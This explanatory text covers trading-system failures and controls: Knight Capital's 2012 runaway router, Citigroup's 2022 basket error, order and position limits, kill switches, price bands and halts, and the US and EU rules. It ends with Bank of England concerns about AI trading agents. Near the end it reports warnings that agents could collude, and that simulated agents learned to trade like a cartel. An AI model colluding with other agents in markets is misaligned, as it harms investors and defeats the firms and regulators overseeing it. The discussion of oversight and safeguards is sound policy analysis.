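Xu, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *When Quotes Crumble*, built a simulated market in which the right answer is known. One fast market maker divides a fixed quantity between the two sides of the book. At random moments it temporarily shifts most of that quantity to one side. For example, it might go from bidding for 500 shares and offering 500 to bidding for 100 and offering 900. Sellers can then use up the remaining bids before anyone replaces them, even though the share's value hasn't changed.

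A detection program uses only order book data to find quotes that fell because trades and cancellations emptied the queue. It discards cases that look like news. Three signs of news are that the other side of the book also moved, that an estimate of value based on prices and quantities moved, and that the midpoint didn't recover. A neural network then gives each remaining case a probability. The network scored 36% higher than simple rules on a standard measure of how well a method ranks true cases above false ones.

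The test for whether the price recovered uses prices from after the event, so the full method can label old data but can't guide an agent's decision at the moment the bid drops. Foucault, Kozhan and Tham's classification of harmless price gaps had the same limitation. The study also doesn't examine why market makers withdraw. Its market maker withdraws at random, whereas in 2010 firms withdrew because they had reached their inventory limits or their systems had paused. The detector would probably miss the 2010 crash, because the bid and the ask fell together by dozens of ticks.

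### Knight Capital's eighth server

Most of the programs involved in the 2010 crash worked as their owners intended, but in 2012 a program at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, did not. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what went wrong.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

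In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg, an old function in its order router, with a new function for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The new function used the same switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the switch on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter of filled shares, so it kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled.

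Knight's staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg there too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account ended up about $3.5 billion long in some stocks and $3.15 billion short in others, a combined position more than 3,000 times its limit. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

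### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, and created a basket worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority published their findings in 2024.

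Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, and the other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in pieces over the day. The trader had received 711 warnings in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and could dismiss them all without scrolling down. No control rejected the whole basket. A firm cap would have done so, even if it had been set at a hundred times the intended value. The teams that monitored trading were also slow to pass on alerts. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

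| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm meant to do | Fill 212 small customer orders | Sell shares worth $58 million |
| What it did | Made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks | Sold shares worth $1.4 billion |
| Time before it stopped | About 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Effect on prices | Helped move 75 stocks by more than 5% | Sweden's main share index briefly fell about 8% |
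| Firm's loss | More than $460 million | About $48 million |
| Penalty | $12 million | £61.6 million in Britain, about €13 million in Germany |

Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, and the trading firm Getco took it over the following year. Knight's fine was small compared with its loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to check their servers. Citigroup's fine was larger than its loss, so in that case the fine was the stronger incentive.

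### The checks an order has to pass

Suppose an AI agent is meant to buy $1 million of one stock over a day. Because of a fault, it doesn't register its completed trades, and it sends an order for $100,000 every tenth of a second. The table shows what each control would do. The settings for the controls inside the firm are invented.

| Control | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Simulated exchange | Finds the fault if the test includes missing trade reports |
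| Order limit | $500,000 per order | Every order passes |
| Position limit | $5 million | Stops the agent after 5 seconds |
| Message limit | 100 messages a second | Every order passes |
| Kill switch | A person presses it after two minutes | Stops the agent at $120 million |
| Exchange price band | 5% from the recent average price | Pauses the stock if the price rises fast enough |
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7% | Has no effect |

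**Testing** is the only control that works before any money is at risk, so it can be slow and thorough. It finds faults in situations that somebody thought to test. It is much worse at showing how rivals will react, for the same reason that a backtest is. Firms can limit the damage from faults that testing missed by starting a new program with one stock and a tiny position. They also need to test how to undo a change, as Knight's staff discovered.

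**Order and position limits** sit between the program and the exchange, and specialised hardware can apply them in well under a microsecond. An order limit catches typing errors like Citigroup's. A position limit adds up completed and pending orders, so it also catches a series of small mistakes. But either limit can block a trade that would reduce the firm's risk. If Mara has bought fund shares and her program has reached its limit in futures, it can't sell the futures that would protect her from a fall. Good limits therefore exempt orders that reduce risk, so the control system needs data on all of the firm's positions. Warnings that a trader can dismiss are a much weaker control, especially when there are as many as the 711 in Citigroup's case.

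**Message limits** catch programs that get stuck in a loop. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second while handling just 212 customer orders. But cancellations also count as messages, so a market maker that reaches the limit during a burst of news can't withdraw its stale quotes when snipers are most likely to trade against them. Exchanges and firms can avoid this by exempting cancellations from the limit.

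**A kill switch** cancels a program's resting orders and blocks new ones. An automatic switch can act within microseconds of a breach, while a person needs seconds or minutes to notice the problem and be sure enough to act. At Knight, each minute of delay cost about $10 million. But a kill switch doesn't close the positions a program has already built up. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares in a market that could move against it. A firm in that situation needs another program, or traders working by phone, to close its positions in an orderly way.

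**Price bands** protect the market from a program that its owner has failed to stop. For large US companies, exchanges reject trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes during most of the day. If the best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction. These rules, which regulators introduced after 2010, would have prevented the trades at one cent. They don't stop a slower move, because the average follows the price. A share that rises 4% every five minutes never reaches the band but is up more than 40% after 45 minutes.

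Trading pauses in some securities can also disrupt the prices of others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can't do so safely when trading in the fund or some of those shares is paused. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings.

**Market-wide halts** are the last control to trigger. US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, when investors were reacting to real news about the pandemic. In the 2010 crash, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell only about 9%, so the market-wide halt was not triggered.

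A trading halt gives long-term investors the time they lack in a fast crash. CME's five-second pause in 2010 seems to have done this, though prices might have turned anyway. But investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. China introduced halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute stop after a 5% fall and an early close after 7%. The market reached both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the system that evening. The halts gave investors a reason to sell quickly, though they also had reason to sell because China's currency was falling that week.

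### What the law requires

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 makes the broker responsible for every order sent to an exchange under its name, including customers' orders. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, partly to stop brokers from letting some fast customers bypass the brokers' checks. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must block it if it exceeds a set credit or capital limit, has an obviously wrong price or size, or duplicates another order. The broker must keep control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify each year that they meet the rule. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight.

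The European Union's rules go into more detail about the programs themselves. Under MiFID II and its technical standards, a firm that uses trading algorithms has to:

- test them away from the live market, and set limits on instruments, order values, positions and venues before putting them into use;
- limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem;
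- be able to cancel all its orders on all exchanges at once.

Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in those five seconds, so the alert cannot replace limits that block orders. Exchanges have duties too, including halting trading after large price moves and limiting how many unexecuted orders a member sends for each trade. Britain kept most of these rules when it left the EU.

The EU also requires firms whose algorithms act as market makers to sign an agreement with the exchange and quote for much of the trading day. They may stop quoting in exceptional circumstances such as extreme volatility. The rule improves liquidity on ordinary days, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep buying in a crash like that of 2010.

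### The Bank of England looks at agents

The most detailed official discussion of how AI agents change these risks is *Monsters in the deep?*, a May 2024 speech by Jonathan Hall. Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. He thought investment firms could build "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous programs that their own traders only partly understand. As Kitco (2024) reported, he wanted firms to test such agents extensively against each other before using them. Such tests would show how rivals react, which ordinary tests can't.

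At that stage the risk was mostly hypothetical. Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee's members later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in April 2026 and told them it was simulating AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). That month the Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank and the FCA for specific work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*.

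Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden set out the problem most fully on 30 June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She accepts that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but is concerned that agents may respond in similar ways to the same trigger and make a fall in prices worse. In her view, the question now includes whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

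Limits at each firm don't stop many firms' agents from selling at once. Suppose 200 firms each run an agent with a position limit of $20 million, and all the agents read the same alarming report and sell $20 million each. Together they sell $4 billion, about the size of the 2010 fund's order, possibly in less than 20 minutes. No agent exceeds its limit, and no firm's kill switch is triggered.

Breeden therefore asks whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presents this as a subject for research, along with building public policy goals into agents' objectives. The Bank is already studying herding in the simulated market of Project Logos.

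A switch that stopped only AI agents would be hard to design, because whoever used it would have to know which orders came from agents. EU exchanges must already be able to identify orders from algorithms and tell the algorithms apart, which helps. But a code for each firm's algorithm doesn't show that 30 of them depend on the same language model. And if agents were also doing much of the buying, switching them all off would remove the bids that sellers needed. An ordinary trading halt avoids this problem by stopping everyone.

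Having a person oversee every action won't work either, at least on a large scale, and Breeden calls relying on it unrealistic. If an agent makes 1,000 trades a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. Human oversight can also fail, as it did at Citigroup, where the person in the loop dismissed the warnings.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech called *Principals and Agents*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Simulated agents have learned to trade like a cartel, but only after very long training in simple markets. Amplified volatility and disappearing liquidity both occurred in 2010 with programs that did not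 learn, so AI isn't necessary for either.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee met on 19 November and published its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) a week later. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee believes there is still only limited use of agents in systemically important functions. It wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. It also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each agent does what its owner intended.

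The committee also noted that when an agent's transaction goes wrong, a firm needs to establish which system started it, whom that system represented and what it had permission to do. This is easy if a bank runs its own agent, but harder if a customer's agent, built by one company on another company's model, logs in to a brokerage account. Some financial institutions have already restricted such access.

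### How much the existing rules already cover

Much of this needs no new law. The EU defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. A language-model agent that places its own orders fits that definition, as Mara's program does, and the firm that runs it has the same duties to test it, limit it and be able to stop it. In the United States, a broker whose customers connect their own agents still has to check every order. A hard limit applies to the order itself, whether a simple rule or a neural network produced it. The same cap would have stopped Citigroup's $444 billion basket if an agent had entered it.

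The Bank of England partly agrees. Its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* paper on AI argues that firms' risk management and existing supervision can help reduce the risks, including those from agents. Hall has also described the task as successfully applying the established rules for human traders to AI agents, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*.

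Some of the rules are easier to apply to a fixed program than to an agent. EU firms have to test an algorithm again after a substantial change. If an outside company updates the language model behind an agent, the trading firm may not know what changed. Even without an update, Barton and colleagues found that leading models often changed their choice when asked the same question twice, so passing a test once is weaker evidence of how an agent will decide next time. Learning agents can change with every trade. Rules that depend on a trader's intention, such as the ban on spoofing, are also hard to apply to learning agents.

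The larger gap in the rules on testing and limits is that they require each firm to control its own orders, but nobody has to estimate the total that 200 agents at different firms would sell on the same news. Regulators could ask firms which models they depend on and run their agents through the same stress scenario, as they already do with banks' balance sheets. Until they do, the main protection against many agents selling at once is the trading halt that already exists for people and ordinary programs, which takes effect after prices have fallen a long way.
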